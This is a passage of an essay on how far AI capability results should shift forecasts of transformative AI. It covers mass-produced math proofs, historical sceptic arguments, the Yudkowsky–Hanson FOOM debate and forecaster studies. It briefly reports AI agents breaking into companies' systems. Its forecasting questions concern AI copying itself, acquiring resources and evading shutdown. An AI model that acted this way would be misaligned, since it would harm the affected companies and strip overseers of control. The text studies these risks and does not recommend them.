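Results published together can be far from independent. On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, the largest batch of solutions that year. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to one internal model, which used on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If the 372 results were treated as independent,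 each with the same ratio of 1.1, the ratios would multiply to more than a quadrillion, which would make almost anyone certain of transformative AI by 2035.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Some of the results depend on each other. The model proved that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, but this proof relies on two other new results from the same release and would fail if either were wrong.

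The results also share techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". This is impressive evidence that the model can carry an idea from one field to another, but it also means that the two solutions had a common cause.

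The number of solutions matters more for some hypotheses than for others. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's earlier successes an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics, and one genuine example is enough to show that. Estimating how often AI succeeds requires many attempts, including the failures. OpenAI's model had results on about 9% of the problems it tried. Readers also need results on different kinds of problems to judge whether the skill is broad. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find by search, so the model was doing more than searching for counterexamples.

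The number of results matters much less for estimates of transformative AI. In the earlier illustration, someone gave 20% to transformative AI by 2035, 50% to AI that masters what machines can check and stalls on the rest, and 30% to progress soon stopping almost everywhere. One famous proof raised the 20% to 26%. More proofs would keep lowering the probability of the third possibility, but they are equally likely under the first two, so they could never raise the credence in transformative AI above 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%.

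The 32 solutions are still more than one piece of evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both solved famous problems with different models, so one company's lucky training run can't explain all the solutions. But the two companies use similar methods, and mathematical results are unusually easy to check. For claims about AI outside mathematics, the 32 solutions should probably count as two or three pieces of evidence.

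### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a much larger update. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) calls the speed of progress in mathematics a "really important update". In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

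Patel's argument doesn't require each theorem to be separate evidence. He accepts that AI has shown little sign of asking deep new questions or founding new fields of mathematics. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model measurably better. He expects persistence and an ability to connect existing ideas, which AI has shown in mathematics, to help a lot there. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

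If Patel is right, machines can check AI research, and an AI that masters it might then overcome its other weaknesses. In the illustration, someone who had reached 29% after seeing many proofs might decide that there is an even chance of this. They would then move half of the 71% they gave to a stall to transformative AI, bringing its total to 64%. The argument about AI research would have moved them much further than any number of theorems could. Like the reader who realises how much of AI research is writing code, they would be seeing a new connection between things they already knew.

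Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is in choosing a measure that AI can improve on without gaming it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters a new video game. He also thinks better learning methods tend to be useful everywhere, because researchers invented the transformer for translation and it also worked for images. This view is close to Epoch's deep world. But Patel also says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says a model able to solve Millennium problems still can't edit his videos, so success in mathematics has not yet carried over to everything else.

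Patel also cites evidence from outside mathematics. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of this acceleration was probably due to its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. METR's finding is the strongest of these because it comes from an outside evaluator and is about the speed of AI research itself. The OpenAI figure measures researchers' use of AI, which could rise quickly without a similar rise in discoveries.

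Other well-informed people still disagree after seeing the same theorems. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Kokotajlo's odds are more than four times Erdil's. If both gave the next hundred theorems the same likelihood ratio, their odds would still differ by the same factor.

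## Arguments for dismissing a result and for taking alarm

Most people who hear about a capability result already have a general reason to dismiss such news or worry about it, and few estimate a likelihood ratio. Some of these reasons are more than 60 years old, and each contains something true. The error is usually in the inference from the true part to the conclusion.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

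In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused AI researchers of a "first step fallacy". They treated an early success as the first step towards machine intelligence, which assumes that the remaining steps exist. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research for decades, compared them to someone who climbs a tree and believes they are getting closer to the moon, a line from *Mind over Machine* that the mailing-list post *Hubert Lederer Dreyfus and Herbert Paul Grice* quotes. As an argument for dismissing a result, it goes like this:

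1. A method can succeed again and again and still never reach the goal, because of an obstacle further on.
2. Nobody knows that current AI methods will meet no such obstacle.
3. So success with these methods is no evidence that they will reach the goal.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a walker in thick fog follows a path uphill, hoping to reach a hut at 1,000 metres. The walker thinks the path is equally likely to end at each multiple of 100 metres up to 1,000. With ten possible endings, the chance of reaching the hut is 10%. Once the walker has passed 100 metres, nine endings remain and the chance is 11%. Past 500 metres it is 20%, and past 800 it is 50%.

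Bar-Hillel was therefore nearly right about first steps, since passing 100 metres has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. But each further stretch rules out another place where the path could have ended. Dreyfus's comparison to climbing a tree to reach the moon seems stronger because everyone already gives that zero probability, so no amount of climbing could change their estimate. AI is different because nobody knows how far current methods go.

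AI can also keep improving at tasks that don't test a remaining obstacle. In the earlier illustration, AI might master whatever machines can check and stall on the rest, and then no number of theorems could raise a credence in transformative AI by 2035 above 29%. So a dismissive reader should say what the obstacle is, as Dreyfus did. He thought computers lacked the vast common knowledge that people use to find their way through the world. A chess program provides almost no evidence about that obstacle, but a program that can hold an ordinary conversation is evidence against it.

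The computer scientist Cal Newport made a current version of the argument two months before the Riemann proof, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He wrote that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away" and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. A reader who agrees should ask which tasks AI can't do until those innovations arrive. The proof counts against the view if proving the Riemann hypothesis would have been on that list in September, and otherwise leaves the view mostly intact.

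### The chess precedent

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Simon had predicted the year before that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took 40 years, and Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, could only play chess. Readers who dismiss new results conclude that whenever a machine does a task people thought required general intelligence, the task didn't require it.

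The Deep Blue precedent is a good reason to raise one estimate, the chance of the result if transformative AI is still far off. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence in transformative AI by 2035 and thinks a new milestone had a 60% chance of occurring if transformative AI arrives by then and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, so their credence rises to 60%. If the precedent leads them to raise the 10% to 30%, the ratio falls to 2 and their credence rises only to 33%. The milestone would be irrelevant only if they raised the second figure to 60%, which one chess match can't justify.

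Yudkowsky explains in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) why such disappointments keep happening. AI wasn't very good in 1974, so if an AI did something impressive that year, it was most likely because the task had an easy solution. The impressive tasks that machines do first tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. He thinks we mostly learned from Deep Blue that a program can play chess using methods that don't carry over to much else.

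How well the precedent applies to a new result depends on the method behind it. Deep Blue's engineers built it for chess, whereas Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, also writes software and has broken into companies' systems. Marcus's comparison of the proof with Deep Blue still has some merit, because mathematics and chess both let a machine check whether it has succeeded. But a general model that proves theorems is much less likely than a chess computer to have succeeded with a trick that works on only one problem.

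### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for not updating much in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they don't expect AI's effects to be small. But they think that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, and that deployment is slow because companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Better AI can't remove most of these limits, because they lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost.

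Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning in both directions. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in their essay surged. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that this was strange because they had never predicted that AI's capabilities would stop improving. A weak model was therefore no evidence for their view, and a breakthrough the next day would be no evidence against it. This is a good argument for a likelihood ratio near 1 between their view and the view that superintelligence will soon transform everything, since both predict rapid progress in capabilities. But a reader who had thought a stall likely should still consider both views more likely after a breakthrough.

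The two have since paid more attention to one exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In 2025 they explained that they had said little about it because they thought the outside limits would remain. The following July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. He takes the possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it."

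Anthropic then published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing. In a note that September, Narayanan listed the stages between handing tasks to AI and an intelligence explosion: automating the tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, and self-improvement. Reaching one stage doesn't guarantee reaching the next. He pointed to software teams where AI writes nearly all the code, but which still need people and release software only moderately faster. By the chain formula, evidence grows weaker over so many steps, although it disappears only if one of them carries no support at all.

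In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They think AI is improving much faster on tasks a machine can check than on open-ended ones. In their first tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. A result showing that AI can do good open-ended research would therefore matter to them, but a proof of a famous conjecture wouldn't show that.

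Slow adoption is less reassuring about catastrophe than about jobs. A hospital can delay AI by declining to buy it, but the companies whose systems AI agents broke into in 2026 hadn't adopted those agents. Separately, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this needs no scientific breakthrough. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this view deeply wrong, though it allows that their policy proposals may be right for other reasons. The break-ins are evidence against the claim that control is easy, but they would be stronger evidence if nobody had been able to stop the agents, or if the test environments had been set up properly.

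### Alarms that came to nothing

Fears about AI safety have taken over public debate at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, according to Sinha (2026) in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*. Because civilisation has survived, many people infer that the next warning will be wrong too.

Scott Alexander answers them in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A patient wants to try an experimental drug, and a doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned only that a given dose might kill, not that it would.

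Alexander works out how much three safe steps should count, using the fear that sending new weapons to Ukraine would provoke a nuclear attack. On one theory, each new weapon has a 2% chance of doing so, and on the other it has none. Someone starts with even odds, and three weapons arrive without an attack. The dangerous theory gave that outcome a probability of 0.98³, or 94%, and the safe theory gave it 100%. The new credence in the dangerous theory is

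0.94 / (0.94 + 1) = 48.5%

Three false alarms have lowered confidence in this warning by one and a half percentage points, and it would take 109 safe steps to bring it below 10%. People lose confidence much faster in warnings that claim a higher risk, as the table shows for those who start at 50%.

| Danger the warner claims for each step | Credence in the warner's theory after three safe steps |
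|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

So the false-alarm argument works against someone who said in 2023 that the next model would almost certainly kill everyone, but hardly at all against someone who gave it a 2% chance. Alexander adds that when a warner loses credibility, listeners should return to their own earlier estimate, which needn't be zero. If a pundit keeps wrongly announcing an old dictator's death, the dictator's risk of dying is still the actuarial risk for his age.

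Past safety is also weaker evidence when the danger rises with each step. A party that might end democracy doesn't become more likely to do so with each election it wins, so a run of safe elections is reassuring about the next. But a drug gets more dangerous as the dose goes up, so surviving 500 mg is little evidence that 1,000 mg is safe. Alexander thinks AI is like the drug, because it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems in 2500. AI could in fact do this by 2026. But a sceptic can accept that AI was bound to become dangerous in this sense and still deny that it is bound to cause a catastrophe at some level of ability, since nobody has shown that AI has an equivalent of the drug's lethal dose.

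In the 1970s the mathematician James Lighthill recommended, by Dreyfus's account, that Britain stop funding AI research because earlier optimistic predictions had failed. Dreyfus, a fellow sceptic, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Lighthill hadn't explained the failures well enough to rule out a program that would soon overcome them. Failed predictions of disaster are likewise much better evidence if someone can explain why the disaster didn't happen and why that reason still holds.

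The alarmed side has also been better at predicting AI's capabilities than its effects on society. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that this side has predicted what AI would be able to do better than many of its critics have. He notes that superforecasters in 2022 gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, whereas a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 has held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that Kokotajlo's technical predictions were "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly weren't even in the right direction. Readers therefore have good reason to trust such forecasters about the next capability, but less reason to trust their predictions of its social effects.

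### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts complain that as soon as a machine does something, sceptics stop calling it intelligence and name a harder task. Yudkowsky thinks this complaint is partly unfair, because when a machine passes a test, observers learn about the test as well as the machine. Early milestones tend to disappoint for the same reason.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI is generally capable and, separately, a 30% chance that a certain task has an easy solution. A generally capable AI would certainly manage the task. A narrow AI would manage it half the time if it has an easy solution and never if it doesn't. If an AI then does the task, the probability that AI is generally capable rises to 43%, and the probability that the task has an easy solution rises to 70%. A sceptic who reports only the second change and an enthusiast who reports only the first each leave out a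 change that the result supports.

The next step is to look at how the AI did it. If it used tricks that work only on that task, as Deep Blue did, the sceptic is right to retire the milestone, and most of the rise from 10% to 43% should be reversed. If it used a general method, retiring the milestone ignores evidence. Replacing the milestone is legitimate when the sceptic can point to something in the method that justifies it, and would have accepted the same reason before knowing the result. The sceptic should also name the new milestone before AI reaches it.

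Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot wouldn't unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. Another said that programs wouldn't score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense. The best score at the time was 50% to 60%, and a few months later a program scored about 70%. The prediction had not yet been proved wrong when Yudkowsky wrote about it, but he thought the silence was more significant, because someone who can say what AI won't do in ten years should find it easy to say what it won't do in two.

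People who expect AGI soon can also move the goalposts. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* points out that Metaculus's forecast for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year, and calls this kicking the can down the road. It concedes that this isn't inherently wrong, and that nobody can say exactly when a series of reasonable adjustments becomes a repeated mistake. The test for sceptics applies here too. When Greenblatt postponed his forecast after GPT-5, he gave reasons based on measured progress. A forecaster who moves the date only because the old one is about to pass should also ask what was wrong with the old forecast.

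### Smoke without a fire alarm

Yudkowsky opens his 2017 essay with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people in a smoky room hesitate mostly for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but he thinks it helps because everybody hears it, so everybody can leave without embarrassment.

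He expects plenty of smoke from AI but no alarm. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Until a technology is very close, nearly everyone outside the leading project thinks it is far away.
2. So expert doubts sound much the same whether AGI is two years off or 50.
3. No event before AGI itself will convince everyone that it is near.
4. So people who wait for such an event before acting will wait too long.

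Yudkowsky supports the first step by citing Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky adds that AI researchers judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have. When he asked how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do to become something one student can do in a week, the most common answer was five years.

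The second step goes too far. People remember Wright's and Fermi's doubts because they were wrong, and Yudkowsky concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. If experts call a technology distant 90% of the time when it is distant and 60% of the time when it is five years off, their doubts favour a long wait by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That is weak evidence, but a reader shouldn't ignore it.

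The third step has held up well so far. Yudkowsky predicted that breakthroughs would leave people arguing, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not produced agreement about AGI. Other parts of the essay have been less accurate. He expected prominent heads of AI research groups to keep mocking fears of extinction, but Newport was responding to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that AI like theirs could kill billions of people. He also expected any general panic to start with a Hollywood film, but Sinha attributes the alarm of September 2026 to the Hugging Face break-in and a researcher's resignation.

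Yudkowsky also predicted that, shortly before AGI, critics would be pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers. Kapoor and colleagues, whose reviewers rejected the agents' papers, sound a little like those critics. But critics would say the same if AGI were 30 years away, so their saying it is not evidence that AGI is close.

The case for acting early depends less on when AGI will arrive than it first seems. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers spot an alien fleet that will land in 30 years and people start preparing immediately. Preparing now makes sense if there is something useful to do, which Yudkowsky believes and some of his critics don't. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni has proposed waiting for warning signs of AGI, which he calls "canaries" after the birds used in coal mines. *New article from Oren Etzioni* replies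 that this works only if there is ample time between the last warning sign and AGI, which nobody can guarantee.

### What AlphaGo was evidence of

Yudkowsky has also argued from a particular result, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Since 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson had disagreed about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the whole world in weeks or hours, an event Yudkowsky calls "FOOM". Hanson thought progress would come from many companies slowly accumulating specialised tools and knowledge. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, at the recent rate of improvement, programs might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and after three days of playing against itself it was better than any person.

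Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, called AlphaGo Zero evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero did better without it. One laboratory had done this with a fairly simple design, and within about two years Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but thought that if Hanson were right, things "should not look like this."

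Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had claimed only that running an economy takes complicated combinations of tools, not that researchers had found the last simple one, so he didn't see how another could be much evidence either way. In effect he was claiming a ratio close to 1, which seems slightly too low. His view allowed for a result like AlphaGo Zero, but Yudkowsky's, unlike his, gave a reason to expect centuries of accumulated knowledge to be worth so little.

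One reader of the exchange said that years of data showing AI becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would move them much further towards Yudkowsky. The spread of the transformer from translation to images and mathematics is evidence of that kind. Hanson has done better so far on whether one project would leave the others behind, since OpenAI and Anthropic have reached similar results within months of each other. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed the predictions both men made along the way and found Hanson probably a little ahead overall.

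Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo in an online discussion in September 2021. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980, and by that measure AlphaGo beat the best humans only slightly early. He put its stronger successors about six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked the unit in hindsight to make the curve look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, but he also redid the calculation in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and the earlier trend had been about 200 points a year, so Go programs had made 16 years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for better hardware and for a flattering way of measuring the ratings, he settled on about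 ten years ahead of schedule, "a lot bigger" than he had first said.

Christiano still didn't expect AI in general to jump the way Go programs did. Hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind, and he thinks big jumps happen in neglected areas and become rarer as more money and people go into them. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's answer that AlphaGo contained very little that was new and broke the trend anyway, so a small final step can have a large effect. Christiano's rule is also hard to apply because it depends on how broadly the area is defined. Go programs had few people working on them, even though a great many people were working on software in general.

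Whoever is right about Go, it is only one case. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 30% of areas of AI see a sudden jump or that only 10% do. If they pick an area beforehand and it jumps, their confidence in the 30% theory should rise from 50% to 75%, and their estimate of the chance of a jump in the next area from 20% to 25%. But people talk about Go because it jumped. If this person would have noticed a jump in any of 20 areas, at least one was very likely under either theory. Their confidence in the 30% theory should then rise only to 53%, and their estimate for the next area should barely change.

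The argument was also over how likely a fast takeoff is. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, seen as the defender of gradual progress, still gave it about a one-in-three chance.

### When a small update changes what to do

Some alarmed readers would accept all of these discounts but say they hardly matter because the possible loss is so large. That is an argument about what to do, since a larger possible loss can make precautions worthwhile at a lower probability. It doesn't make the disaster more probable, so it can't make a theorem stronger evidence.

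Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50. It pays if the probability of the loss, p, satisfies

p × 50 > 1

which means any probability above 2%. The table shows three people who see a result with a ratio of 3 for that loss.

| Credence before | Credence after | Worth paying before? | Worth paying after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | No | No |
| 1% | 2.9% | No | Yes |
| 10% | 25% | Yes | Yes |

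The person who started at 10% has moved by far the most but has no reason to change what they do, while the person who started at 1% has moved by less than two points and should now take the precaution. An update matters most to someone near a threshold, and different precautions have different thresholds. If the only effective precaution cost 10, it would be worth taking above 20%, and the result would instead change the decision of the person who started at 10%. If the precaution that costs 1 worked only half the time, its threshold would be 4%, and the result wouldn't change anyone's decision.

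Small precautions are easier to justify than drastic ones. The California bill SB 1047, which Alexander defends, would have required safety tests for AI models somewhat larger than any that existed at the time. Its opponents pointed out that earlier, smaller models had turned out to be safe. But a test is a small burden compared with a disaster, so it can be worth doing even if the model will probably pass. Stopping AI development altogether would sacrifice far more, including any cures AI might have helped to find, so justifying it would take a much higher probability of disaster or a much larger potential loss.

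Etzioni has objected that arguing from the stakes is like Pascal's Wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet however unlikely God is. The objection is sound against anyone who relies on the size of the loss alone. If the loss in the example were a million, the precaution would be worth taking at any probability above one in a million, and nobody can tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. The reply is that the argument isn't a Pascal's Wager when the probability isn't tiny. Carlsmith's original estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, and people buy insurance against risks of about that size. Dan Williams is sceptical but knows of no conclusive argument for his scepticism, and he thinks the chance that the alarmed side is right should weigh heavily in societies' decisions.

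Yudkowsky suggests a way to tell doubt about the facts from reluctance to act. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, but feels too uncertain to do anything, should imagine that everyone else gives the same 50% and agrees on what to do. If acting then feels easy, they were held back by the fear of looking foolish, as the students in the smoky room were, and another capability result won't help.

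### Would the opposite result have moved you?

Conservation of expected evidence applies both to readers who dismiss a result and to those who are alarmed by it. Anyone who treats a result as evidence about AI risk should ask whether the opposite result would have shifted their estimate the other way.

Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent, since they said that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect their view, and they gave a reason. Yudkowsky is more even-handed than his reputation might suggest. He admits that he lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because reality turned out more extreme than his own view. In a later conversation with Christiano, he pointed out one finding as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side. Two weeks later he said that another, a program reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames, would if true falsify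 Christiano's view of modern AI. He counted evidence for both sides, though he may have been too generous to himself in treating one finding as an iota and the other as a refutation.

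## What studies of forecasters show about updating

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it calls an adversarial collaboration, paying 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work out what would change their minds. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, whom the Institute called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

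The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views, then look for cruxes together.

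| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six cited the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

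Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. When the Institute asked for the best arguments on each side, participants described their opponents' case much as the opponents did. Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change more minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, reports that about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could often run a study together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

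The two groups largely agreed about what AI will eventually be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, becoming certain that such AI is coming could raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.11%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 28%. These figures are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people. A capability result therefore could not close the gap between the groups by showing that such AI is possible.

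A result could matter more as evidence that advanced AI is coming soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being: 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Many sceptics seem to have thought that 2100 was too early for the worst outcomes, and evidence of much faster progress would count against that view.

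### What a question is worth

The participants and the Institute thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of a catastrophe if the event happened. Conservation of expected evidence then gives the probability of a catastrophe if the event doesn't happen.

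An event that would terrify everyone makes a poor question if it almost certainly won't happen, because the likely answer changes nothing. The Institute therefore measures a question's "value of information", which takes account of both the size of each possible update and its probability. One way to calculate it starts with the uncertainty in a credence p:

uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

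The Institute measures uncertainty about an event with a logarithmic formula that equals 1 when the event's probability is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The value of a question is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty once the answer is known. The Institute uses logarithms because it thinks a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

In one of its examples, Alice gives a 20% chance to an existential catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it did. If it didn't, her estimate should be

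(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%

Her uncertainty is 0.722 now. It would be 0.855 at 28% and 0.627 at 15.7%, so on average it will be

0.35 × 0.855 + 0.65 × 0.627 = 0.707

The difference, 0.015, is the expected reduction in her uncertainty from learning the answer to the question. That is 2.1% of her present uncertainty, compared with 100% if she learned whether the catastrophe would happen.

At 2.1%, this question would have ranked among the best for the concerned group. At least half the people in each group had some question whose answer would, by their own forecasts, remove 5% to 10% of their uncertainty. That range is probably a little too high, since it uses each person's highest score from a long list of quick forecasts.

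### The best crux closes a twentieth of the gap

The Institute also measured how much each question would narrow the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. It would narrow the disagreement more than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

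In a typical pair, whom the Institute calls Blake and Yael, Blake is a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, while Yael puts it at 22.9%. If METR reports these abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely moves, so the gap grows from about 23 points to 30. If METR doesn't, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Both think the finding is unlikely, so on average they should end up about one point closer, or 5% of the gap. Most of that convergence would come from several years passing without the finding.

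The participants also forecast how several advances in AI would change their estimates. The table gives the median answers. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not fit together as one person's view.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens, if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
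| AI creates and deploys new AI software on its own | 10%, 2% | 30%, 21% | 0.21%, 0.10% |
| The computing needed for top performance falls 100-fold within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 23% | 0.30%, 0.10% |
| METR finds the three dangerous abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1.00%, 0.10% |

The first row comes closest to recording, years in advance, how informed people thought they should react to something like the Riemann proof. The sceptics expected to raise their estimate slightly, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The concerned group's median estimate was lower if AI solved such problems. These were ten-minute forecasts, and probably few participants were picturing the most famous problem in mathematics, so the figures don't settle how anyone should react to the real proof. But they show that people who feared AI in 2023 didn't think success in mathematics would make them much more afraid.

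The sceptics expected a much larger update from the METR finding. They thought it would multiply their estimate by ten, because it would show them a dangerous ability they had so far seen mainly in theoretical arguments. The concerned participants disagreed about whether it would raise or lower their estimates. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner, and others thought it would mean testers were catching the danger in time.

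People can also imagine different events when they read the same question. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may take "an AI resists being shut down" to mean that a powerful system defies a government, while a sceptic may imagine a minor lab result that only technically meets the definition. They would then forecast different updates even if they would react identically to any actual event.

For each group, the most valuable question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but most sceptics said theirs wouldn't change. A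 reader who trusts one of these groups may therefore learn more from how its members react to a result than from the result itself, provided the members don't all copy one another.

### Better questions from interviews

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) tried a more systematic way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named plausible events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then said by how much. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, which eight superforecasters rated.

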